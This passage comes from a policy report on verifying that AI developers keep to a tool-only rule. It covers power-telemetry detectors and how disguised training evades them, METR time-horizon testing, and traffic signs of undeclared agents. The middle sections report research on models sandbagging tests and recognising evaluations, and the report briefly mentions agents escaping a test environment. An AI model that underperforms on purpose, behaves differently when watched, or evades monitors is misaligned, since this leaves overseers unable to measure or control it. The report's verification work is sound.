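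Almost half of the training runs were attempts to disguise training. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and retrained the detector on them, after which it recognised every disguise it had been trained on. The hardest disguises to detect exploited knowledge of how an earlier detector worked. When the detector had not been trained on one of these, the detection rate was between 43 and 87 per cent. The rate was at least 99.6 per cent for disguised training on several chips at once. This is encouraging because large models need many chips, but the experiments used at most eight chips, all in one machine.

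The operator controls the software that reads these figures, so a dishonest operator could report false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore used a probe that a verifier could own, which clamps around a power cable and senses the current's magnetic field. They made 930 five-second recordings on a single Nvidia H200, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models new to it.

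Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four kinds of disguised training. A detector that had not been trained on a disguise still caught at least 99 per cent of three kinds, but only 48 to 88 per cent of the fourth. Adding a rule that searched for the dip in power during the optimiser update raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98 per cent. In the cases they measured, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

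Clamping a probe onto each of 10,000 chips would be a large job. Kimpson and colleagues studied a single power meter for a whole facility instead. Their method looks for the rhythm of training even if it speeds up or slows down. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

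*V* = (1/*N*) × max over paths [ Σ *L* − Σ |Δ*k*| ]

- *N* is the number of frames.
- *L* is the logarithm of how far the path's frequency stands out from the typical strength in that frame.
- Δ*k* is the number of steps that the path moves up or down between frames, where a step is one sixteenth of a cycle per second.

A path that moves by one step loses one point, so the move raises the score only if the rhythm is at least 2.7 times stronger at the new frequency. Training produces a strong line that drifts slowly enough for the path to follow. Inference produces scattered peaks, and a path that jumps between them loses more points than it gains. In one simulated example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

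When the operator did not disguise the training, this method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A simple meter is enough, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. With the most effective disguise, the method missed 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day of monitoring it caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In a small-scale test, training an equally good model with this disguise required 93 per cent more computing.

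All of these recordings were simulated. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. The meter also responds to any load with a rhythm similar to that of training. In a further test, three more elaborate detectors each classified five kinds of non-training load as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. These loads included a chip's own power controller and a stream of inference requests at regular intervals.

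### Recognising the declared work

The detectors described so far learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead presents a monitor that learned only from recordings of the work the operator had declared. The monitor repeatedly splits the recordings at random. If a few splits are enough to separate a new recording from all the others, it probably shows undeclared work. This approach suits a rule that lists permitted work and bans everything else, because the verifier doesn't have to anticipate every kind of forbidden work or disguise.

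Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 GPU running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, whether disguised or not. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference on a separate test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

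But the monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. A verifier would notice that, but if the recordings include training, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work. They should also record on several days, because with references from a single day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days.

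A monitor this quick could detect training too small to notice in a count of chip-hours. One training pass over the 78 transcripts that made GLM-4.5 a better agent takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. That would take 100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation about three minutes, or 35 windows of five seconds. The verifier would learn from an alarm only that those chips had done something undeclared, which could equally be a harmless experiment.

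### What the studies left out

None of the four studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads:

| Study | Source of the readings | Training covered | Inference covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own sensors | Training and fine-tuning of image and language models | Text generation, image recognition, speech and image generation |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | Fine-tuning of 17 language models | Reading prompts, with no text generated |
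| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | Fine-tuning of one small language model | Reading prompts and generating text |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | Large training runs and fine-tuning | Simulated service to customers |

The detectors might still recognise the part of reinforcement learning that changes the weights, since it also has a backward pass and an optimiser update. That would be very useful at a data centre where no training was allowed. But a tool-only rule lets developers train tools, and the detectors would flag that training too. Training a coding model on single lines and training one on whole projects both involve forward passes, backward passes and updates. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method would also detect permitted training, and that a verifier would need further evidence to tell which run had caused the signal.

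### Rollouts are inference

A rollout is inference, because the weights stay fixed while the model attempts the task. Rollouts often run on the same software that companies use to serve customers, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026). When developers wait for all the rollouts to finish before each update, rollouts take up roughly half to more than 90 per cent of training time.

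Many developers no longer wait. The *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from JetBrains, a company that makes software for programmers. The first Mellum only completed code in an editor. Mellum 2, which has 12 billion weights, also calls tools and carries out multi-step projects, so Mellum has followed the same path as the coding assistant in the earlier examples.

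To train Mellum 2 with reinforcement learning, JetBrains divided a cluster of H200 servers into a small group for training and a larger group for inference. The inference servers continuously generate rollouts, which are attempts at tasks, and send them to a store. The training servers take batches from the store, update the weights and send the new weights back to the inference servers. Meanwhile, a separate cluster can score the rollouts. Each update uses 4,096 rollouts, with 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks. The version of Mellum 2 that answers directly went through 500 updates, or about two million rollouts.

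Suppose such a cluster had 20 servers, of which 4 did the training. A perfect detector of training would flag those 4 and report that the other 16 were running inference. It would report much the same result for a developer with permission to fine-tune a tool on a few servers and serve customers on the rest.

Metering the whole building's power might not help either. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but a full round of rollouts and training can take far longer. Some episodes in Microsoft's desktop training lasted more than 40 minutes. The training servers may produce a faster rhythm of their own because they still have to exchange results with one another, but they may also have to wait for rollouts, and they draw only part of the building's power.

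The simulations give mixed evidence on whether that rhythm would be detectable. The tracker found every run even when the main training run drew only a fifth of the simulated AI power, but the rest of the load in that test came from smaller training jobs, not rollouts. Kimpson and colleagues explicitly exclude runs that give up the synchronous rhythm. In one test of what they call asynchronous training, the three elaborate detectors caught between 47 and 100 per cent of recordings, but that test simulated a rhythm that drifted and slipped, not JetBrains' division of servers.

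Even if a verifier knew that a cluster was running reinforcement learning, the run might mix agentic tasks with others. In Mellum 2's training, 12 to 14 per cent of the tasks were ones JetBrains classed as agentic tool use, including work with calendars, email and customer records. The rest covered mathematics, code, logic, general knowledge and following instructions, and all the tasks went through the same servers in the same run. Some of the mathematics tasks also let the model use a calculator or run programs, so even a complete list of tasks would leave borderline cases.

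### How rollouts differ from customer traffic

A verifier might still be able to use differences in timing. Gholipour and colleagues point out that a developer controls when rollouts begin, whereas customers send requests whenever they like. If the developer starts a batch at once and waits for it to finish, all the chips are busy at first, then some fall idle as the short attempts end while others continue with the long ones. Power use should start high and tail off with each batch. Asynchronous training removes much of this pattern because chips can go straight to the next attempts. Some permitted work, such as summarising a million documents overnight, also arrives in batches.

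Rollouts also repeat tasks. During training, Mellum 2 attempted each task 16 times per update, while few customers would send the same long request 16 times. A verifier would have to find this repetition in network tap data, because power readings cannot show that two requests are identical.

The clearest difference between agent training and serving customers is probably that the weights keep changing during training. A company may serve customers with the same weights for weeks, but JetBrains sent new ones to its inference servers after every update. At two bytes per weight, each delivery was about 24 gigabytes for each copy of the model, and one run had 500 deliveries. After each one, the servers also had to recalculate the stored results for any text they were still processing. Rahman and Tajdari's readings include data traffic to and from the chip, which might show these regular deliveries,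 but none of the four studies looked for them.

This sign may weaken as developers make their systems more efficient. Gholipour and colleagues describe one system that delivers updates about seven times as fast by relying on the fact that fewer than 2 per cent of the weights change at each step. Another uses chips for rollouts when they are not busy serving customers, so a single chip might do both kinds of work within an hour.

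Agent tasks may produce a detectable pattern of chip activity. In a long project, the chip alternates between generating commands and processing their results, with pauses while the tools run. The same pattern appears when a customer uses a coding agent or a mathematics model runs short programs, so detecting it would tell a verifier that some model was using tools, but not whether it was learning from the results.

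### How many alarms can inspectors investigate?

The detector built by Rahman and Tajdari wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the stretches that contained no training. If it gave one verdict on each of 1,000 innocent workloads, inspectors could expect about 31 false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many workloads are guilty. If *h* workloads hide training and the detector catches each with probability *d*, the share of alarms that are genuine is

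*h* × *d* ÷ (*h* × *d* + 1,000 × 0.0306)

The table uses the detector's overall rate of catching training, 98.9 per cent, and its rate against the hardest disguise, 43 per cent.

| Hidden training runs among 1,000 innocent workloads | Genuine alarms if the detector catches 98.9% | Genuine alarms if it catches 43% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 24% | 12% |
| 100 | 76% | 58% |

If cheating is rare, nearly all alarms will be false, even with an excellent detector. Inspectors who have investigated 30 false alarms may not examine the next one carefully.

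Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so the same error rate would produce about 88 false alarms a day on each chip, or about 880,000 on a cluster of 10,000 chips. A verifier would therefore wait for several suspicious readings before raising an alarm. Kimpson required three out of five consecutive windows to be suspicious, and with this rule the monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, the cluster would still produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate is also very uncertain, since less than half an hour of the declared work on the test day was text generation and the rest was idle time.

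A single meter for the building produces far fewer verdicts, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute recording would mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from a whole day and got only 3 false alarms across 2,000 simulated days in which no large training run took place. But inspectors could not tell from the building's meter which chips to examine.

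A verifier could also respond to an alarm by checking records automatically. If network taps had recorded the suspicious chips' traffic, the verifier could re-execute a sample of the work to see whether the chips had done what was declared. People would then need to investigate only the cases that failed this check. Telemetry would help the verifier choose where to look, and false alarms would more often use up computing time than require an inspector to travel.

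### Could the chips report on themselves?

All the figures from Rahman and Tajdari assume that the readings are genuine. They list three mechanisms that would have to be built into chips or their basic software to guarantee this:

1. The monitoring software must get its readings from a part of the chip that the operator cannot alter.
2. The chip must sign the readings with a secret key in its hardware, so that nobody can substitute false readings or send old ones again.
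3. The chip must check at start-up that the monitoring software is the approved version.

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari wrote that these mechanisms had yet to be built for this purpose and asked whether anyone could build them. Their experiments used the ordinary sensors in chips already on sale. Until such mechanisms exist, verifiers can compare the chip's figures with those from an external meter. On a desktop computer doing undisguised work, the correlation between a smart plug's readings and the chip's reported power was about 0.9. Such a comparison should expose crude forgeries of the chip's figures.

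Gargiulo and Kulp expect that verifiers using outside instruments would need physical access to the chips, protection against tampering with the probes, and probably a continuous presence on site. Mechanisms built into the chips would avoid much of this and could cover every chip in a cluster. But rival states would have to trust the same chip, a problem that network taps are meant to avoid.

Trustworthy chips could also record things that no current probe can measure. For example, if an inference chip kept a signed log of every change to its weights, a verifier could see that a service supposedly run for customers was receiving new weights every few minutes. That would address the main weakness of the four studies, which is that most chips in a reinforcement learning run appear to be doing ordinary inference. But the log would look the same whether the model was practising algebra or learning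 to manage a company's email, so the verifier would still have to read the rollouts or test the finished model.

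## Can tests show that a model is not an agent?

A verifier who tests the finished model does not have to trust the developer's account of how it was made. If the coding assistant builds a working web shop when left to run on its own in a scaffold, it can act as an agent, whatever is in its training records. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence that it cannot act as one.

### Four kinds of autonomy test

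Most tests of autonomy use software projects, because a program can check whether the result works. Tests of computer use require the model to operate ordinary applications through a screen, as in the 361 desktop tasks on which Microsoft's small model scored 66 per cent. Both kinds of test give the model a goal.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the model gets no instructions and has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games. Of the four kinds of test, this one comes closest to testing generality, though a model that masters unfamiliar puzzles may still be unable to run a company.

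Research tasks are the most open-ended. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tried several on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (METR, 2026) rates the model well above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on work that a program can check. The main evidence was a task based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. METR also relied on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, so a rival state would want a more independent evaluation.

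### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced it in March 2025. The time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. The length is the time a human expert needs. METR calculates it in three stages:

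1. It pays experienced professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It chooses a scaffold for the model on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. People review runs in which the model may have cheated.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

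*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)))

In this formula, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how much the success rate falls each time the task doubles in length. Suppose the coding assistant has a horizon of 4 hours and a *β* of 0.6. The curve predicts success on 77 per cent of one-hour tasks, 23 per cent of 16-hour tasks and 8 per cent of 64-hour tasks. The 80 per cent horizon is 48 minutes.

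An assistant with a horizon of 4 hours could therefore still do harm on longer projects. A user who let it make ten independent attempts at a 64-hour project, and could easily recognise a good result, would have a 58 per cent chance of getting one. Real attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

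Nor is the horizon the time a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do.

### What the horizon can no longer measure

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 and estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 per cent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

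Models soon reached the limit of what the tests could reliably measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra advises against taking the 12 hours literally. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

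A re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A second re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that different assumptions about the human times change the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves change more. Taking failed human attempts into account raises them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The stable trend is reassuring for forecasters, but an inspector judging a single model has to rely on its less certain horizon.

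METR responded to these limits in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on some abilities, mainly where a program can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, but the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

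Ordinary jobs also remain harder than test tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI ability with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons were not METR's own measurements, but they suggest that an inspector who relied on tidy software tasks would classify some systems as more autonomous than they are in practice.

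### One model, several scores

Once testers have ruled out cheating and leaked answers, a high score shows that the model can do the tasks they used, but a low score may only mean that they failed to draw out the model's abilities.

On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with ARC Prize's standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these ARC Prize figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Neither setup changes the model's weights. The standard setup lets the model carry forward the notes it selects, while the adapted one preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit its context window.

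ARC Prize's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra make it possible to separate the scaffold from the running budget, here the amount of reasoning that the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning added 24 points with the standard setup and almost nothing with the adapted one. Because the effects of reasoning and setup interact, testers cannot measure each separately and add the results. Spending is also a poor measure of reasoning effort. With the standard setup, the test cost about $48,000 at medium effort and $26,000 at maximum effort, because the model finished each game in fewer moves when it reasoned more.

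OpenAI had found the two missing settings itself. In July 2026, puzzled by the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, it turned them on and the score tripled, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol now solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI wanted a high score, but a developer under a tool-only rule would want a low one and would have no reason to tell the inspector which setting was missing.

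Outsiders can also find improvements. The team Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 per cent, using software that anyone can download and run offline, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Elsewhere the scaffold has mattered much less. When METR moved its original tasks to different testing software, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and on the larger set of tasks the difference almost disappeared. Because the effect varies, an inspector cannot apply a standard correction for a poor scaffold. METR's comparison also counted prompting as part of the scaffold, so to isolate the effect of prompting, testers would have to change only the wording of the instructions.

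Further training can add more capability, as training on 78 demonstrations did for GLM-4.5. A thorough test would vary the scaffold, the instructions, the running budget and the weights. It would also try combinations of these changes, since a model that seems to need training may only need a better memory.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model may also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) found in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without being told to fail, gave more wrong answers in arithmetic when it had reason to expect that a high score would lead to the removal of its abilities. Under a tool-only rule, a dishonest developer might also train a model to do badly on tests.

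*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used to study detection. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models by studying their answers, examining their internal activations, and training them further. It could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Methods that used only the answers failed, and the activations gave some useful but unreliable signals.

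Training was much better at restoring the missing ability. One correct demonstration of the task returned the sandbagging models to full performance. Honest models sometimes improved too, so the improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. That is a serious problem for proving deception, but it matters less under a tool-only rule, which covers what a model can do after modest changes. If one demonstration turns the coding assistant into an agent, the inspector doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging.

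An earlier experiment shows where this method may stop working. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide abilities and then tried to recover them. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could only score the model's attempts. But training may be unreliable if nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the hidden ability exceeds what people can do. Demonstrations of running a company for a year would also be hard to get.

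In both experiments, the researchers had created the underperformance themselves and knew what full performance was. An inspector would not know whether the assistant was holding back or how well it could perform. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes improved software for catching deliberate underperformance, which METR now uses in its own tests, but gives no success rate.

### Models that recognise tests

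Sandbagging would be easier for a model that can distinguish a test from real work. METR reports that AI systems typically detect when people are testing them and behave better when they do. METR adds that capable models may also hold back their performance.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which came from tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Both were better at telling them apart when the transcript showed an agent at work, which is a problem for tests of autonomy. The models in that study are now more than a year old.

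A model can recognise a test without deliberately failing it, so signs of recognition would only give a verifier a reason to investigate further. METR is considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy but doubts whether they will be feasible. Long projects are even harder to simulate. A simulated web shop, for example, needs customers, suppliers and a bank that remain believable for weeks.

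### Can testers look inside instead?

Interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, might avoid these problems, but so far it works best as a check on other tests. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that when researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, the model behaved worse in some cases. An inspector could do the same to the coding assistant and see whether its success rate changed. METR is exploring probes that would detect when a model is reasoning about being tested.

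None of this measures agentic capability. Arghal and colleagues read plans from a model's activations, but the plans covered only a few moves on a small grid. Boddy and Joseph's probes for agency remain untested. Nobody appears to have shown that activations can be used to estimate the length of the projects a model could finish.

This may well stay difficult, because whether the assistant completes a project depends on hundreds of passes through the network, the results the scaffold returns and the notes the assistant keeps. Activations from one pass show what the model is computing at that moment, but not how it would perform with a better memory or after another day of training. Interpretability can give a verifier reason to doubt a low score, but for now the verifier couldn't use it to certify that a model is only a tool.

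### Lower bounds and upper bounds

In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities and, with enough effort, assess some risks of people misusing it. But they argue that tests cannot establish an upper bound on those abilities, reliably forecast what future models will do, or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. They consider these limits fundamental to current methods and conclude that tests should not be the main way of ensuring that AI is safe.

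A tool-only rule needs an upper bound, so the argument seems to rule out certification by testing. Testing can still help if the concern is that a developer or customer will turn the coding assistant into an agent. The inspector can try to do it first, with better engineers and more money than the likely violator. Failure would be good evidence that the conversion is hard, though not that it is impossible. Barnett and Thiergart think tests can assess similar risks from misuse. The test would not cover a model that resists the inspector's efforts, or a violator with a method the inspector has never seen.

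The inspector's effort must include fine-tuning. In both sandbagging experiments training recovered abilities that the models did not otherwise show, and a violator with the weights could train them too. The inspector also needs a safety margin. Suppose the rule forbids horizons above 8 hours. The verifier takes the upper end of METR's confidence interval from January 2026 and doubles it, to allow for better scaffolds that nobody has found yet:

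| Model | Estimated horizon | Upper end of interval | Doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 1.8 hours | 3.5 hours | Pass |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 3.4 hours | 6.7 hours | Pass |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 8.0 hours | 16 hours | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 12.2 hours | 24 hours | Fail |

All four estimates are below the limit, but only the two weaker models pass after the doubling, which is an arbitrary margin. Changing two settings tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3. Scores and horizons are different quantities, but this result is a reason to avoid small margins. Larger margins, however, would rule out more useful tools.

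*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. The maker of the coding assistant would have to explain why the test projects represent the work the rule is concerned with, why the testers' methods revealed what the model can do, and why the list of feared uses is complete. If the developer could not justify the assumptions, or if the tests showed unacceptable danger, development would have to stop.

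This puts the burden of proof on the developer. An upper bound can then at least be set in law, even if it may not be possible to establish one scientifically. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot be justified well at present, so a strict regulator might refuse almost every general-purpose model, while a lenient one would be accepting arguments that nobody can check.

### A test for a tool-only rule

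Inspectors would therefore do better to measure how capable a model becomes after a set amount of work to make it an agent than to ask whether it already is one. The rule would have to specify how many engineers do this work and for how long, how much computing they may use for training, which demonstrations and scaffolds they start with, and how many attempts the model gets at each project. The test would also need several kinds of project, so that a developer could not pass by making the model bad at just one, such as web shops.

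The inspectors would need testing as well. Before each round, an independent team could secretly include some models that it knew to be capable agents and had trained to underperform, as the British institute did. If the inspectors failed to restore those models' abilities, their failure to find such abilities in the coding assistant would be weak evidence that it lacked them.

Such a test requires access to the weights, which could stay inside a secure evaluation facility. The inspectors would also be trying to build the system that the rule forbids, so they would need legal permission and stronger containment than the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

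The result would be a series of measurements. The coding assistant might have a horizon of 10 minutes as sold, one hour in a public scaffold, and 12 hours after two engineers had spent a week training it. If the limit were 8 hours, it would pass the first two tests and fail the third. The rule should set the amount of effort to test based on how quickly inspectors would notice a developer converting the tool into an agent. If a developer could work on this undetected for a month, inspectors should test what a month's work can achieve.

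## Could deployment records expose undeclared agents?

How much conversion work inspectors need to test depends on how soon somebody would notice a conversion, and the first sign might appear in the records of the provider, the company that runs the model for customers. Suppose the coding assistant is approved as a tool that suggests lines of code. Its maker is also the provider and sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. One customer writes a scaffold that calls the model in a loop and leaves it to build web shops alone. The scaffold runs on the customer's computer, so the provider receives only the requests.

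Those requests still reveal a lot, because each one usually contains the record of the job so far, ending with the latest tool result. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes steps that begin with a user's message from steps that begin with a tool's result. When a person hands over a job, only the first step begins with a user's message.

### An hour of chat and an hour of agent work

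The table compares four invented customers over one hour. The first is a person chatting with the model, and the second is the agent building a web shop. The other two are publishers who use the model only to translate. One sends 240 separate product descriptions, and the other sends a novel page by page, including the earlier pages each time so that names and style stay consistent.

| In one hour | Person chatting | Agent loop | Product descriptions | Novel |
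|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 20 | 240 | 240 | 120 |
| Time between calls | 3 minutes | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Input tokens, first call | 2,100 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Input tokens, last call | 11,600 | 129,500 | 1,500 | 120,500 |
| Total input tokens | 137,000 | 16.7 million | 360,000 | 7.3 million |
| Total output tokens | 8,000 | 48,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
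| Calls that return a tool's result | 0 | 239 | 0 | 0 |
| Messages from a person | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sizes are realistic. The agent's average call has about 70,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, close to the medians of 70,026 and 188 that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* for an agent platform run by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The chat's average input, just under 7,000 tokens, is close to the average in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to hundreds of models.

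The agent sends about 120 times as much text as the person, and nearly all of it is repeated. But a provider that looked only for fast, unattended calls would also flag both publishers. Checking whether the input grows from call to call would rule out the product descriptions but not the novel. Only the tool results distinguish the novel from the agent, and they would no longer do so if the publisher let the model look up names in a glossary. The provider also relies on the customer's software to label correctly which text came from a person and which from a tool.

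### Which signs hold up in real traffic?

Timing is a weaker sign of an agent than the example suggests. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, analysed 121 million calls in four of Microsoft's workplace products and found a median pause of 6 to 10 seconds in each, including the ordinary chat product. On Ant's platform, the median time between calls was 8 seconds in automatic tool loops and 17 seconds after a user's message. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) explains that an agent's pauses depend on how fast its tools run, not on how fast a person thinks. It also finds that agent traffic is structured more like offline batch processing than chat, which raises the same problem as the publishers did.

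Counting calls per human message works better. Microsoft's Deep Research, an agent that searches and writes reports, made 9.4 calls per user message, while the chat product made 2.5. The median session had 13 calls in Deep Research and 3 in chat. But even in chat, 60 per cent of calls came without new human input, because chat products now use tools too. A limit high enough that no chat session exceeded it would miss many agents.

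Providers also record how much of each input they have already processed, since reusing stored results saves computing. Stored results covered 80 per cent of Deep Research's input and 27 per cent of chat's. This sign of an agent depends partly on how the provider runs its servers. When Deep Research's next call to the same model went to a different group of servers in the region, average reuse fell from 89 to 29 per cent.

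Human use varies with the time of day and the day of the week. Anthropic's economic index report of June 2026 found that people ask Claude for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and that the personal share of conversations rises from about 35 per cent on weekdays to almost 50 per cent at weekends. On Ant's platform, tasks started by software were spread more evenly through the day than tasks started by people. An account that is as busy at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m. is probably running software, but that software may well be doing a routine job, such as translating a catalogue, rather than acting as an autonomous agent.

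Software started 36 per cent of the tasks on Ant's platform, but these tended to be shorter than the tasks people started. Half of them ended within 8 seconds, and only one in a hundred lasted more than about 5 minutes, compared with 21 seconds and 24 minutes for tasks that people started. Tasks that no person started are therefore not necessarily the most autonomous, and a rule against them would mostly prohibit small chores. A long run doesn't prove ability either. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes agents that get stuck trying to recover from failed tool calls and use many turns without making progress.

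### How much autonomy do people give agents?

The most direct measurements come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition covers much more than autonomous general agents, and many permitted tools would meet it.

Anthropic could measure how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. A verifier who flagged every turn above 45 minutes would have flagged roughly one in a thousand, and most of those would have been ordinary programming.

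To study customers' own agents, Anthropic had Claude assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. About 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude found human involvement in 67 per cent of calls for complex work and 87 per cent for the simplest tasks. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but was almost always right when it reported none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

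How autonomously an AI system works depends on the product as well as the model. According to the June 2026 report, the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions scored higher for autonomy even when both products used the same model. Inspectors who know only which model a customer uses therefore know little about how closely anyone directs it.

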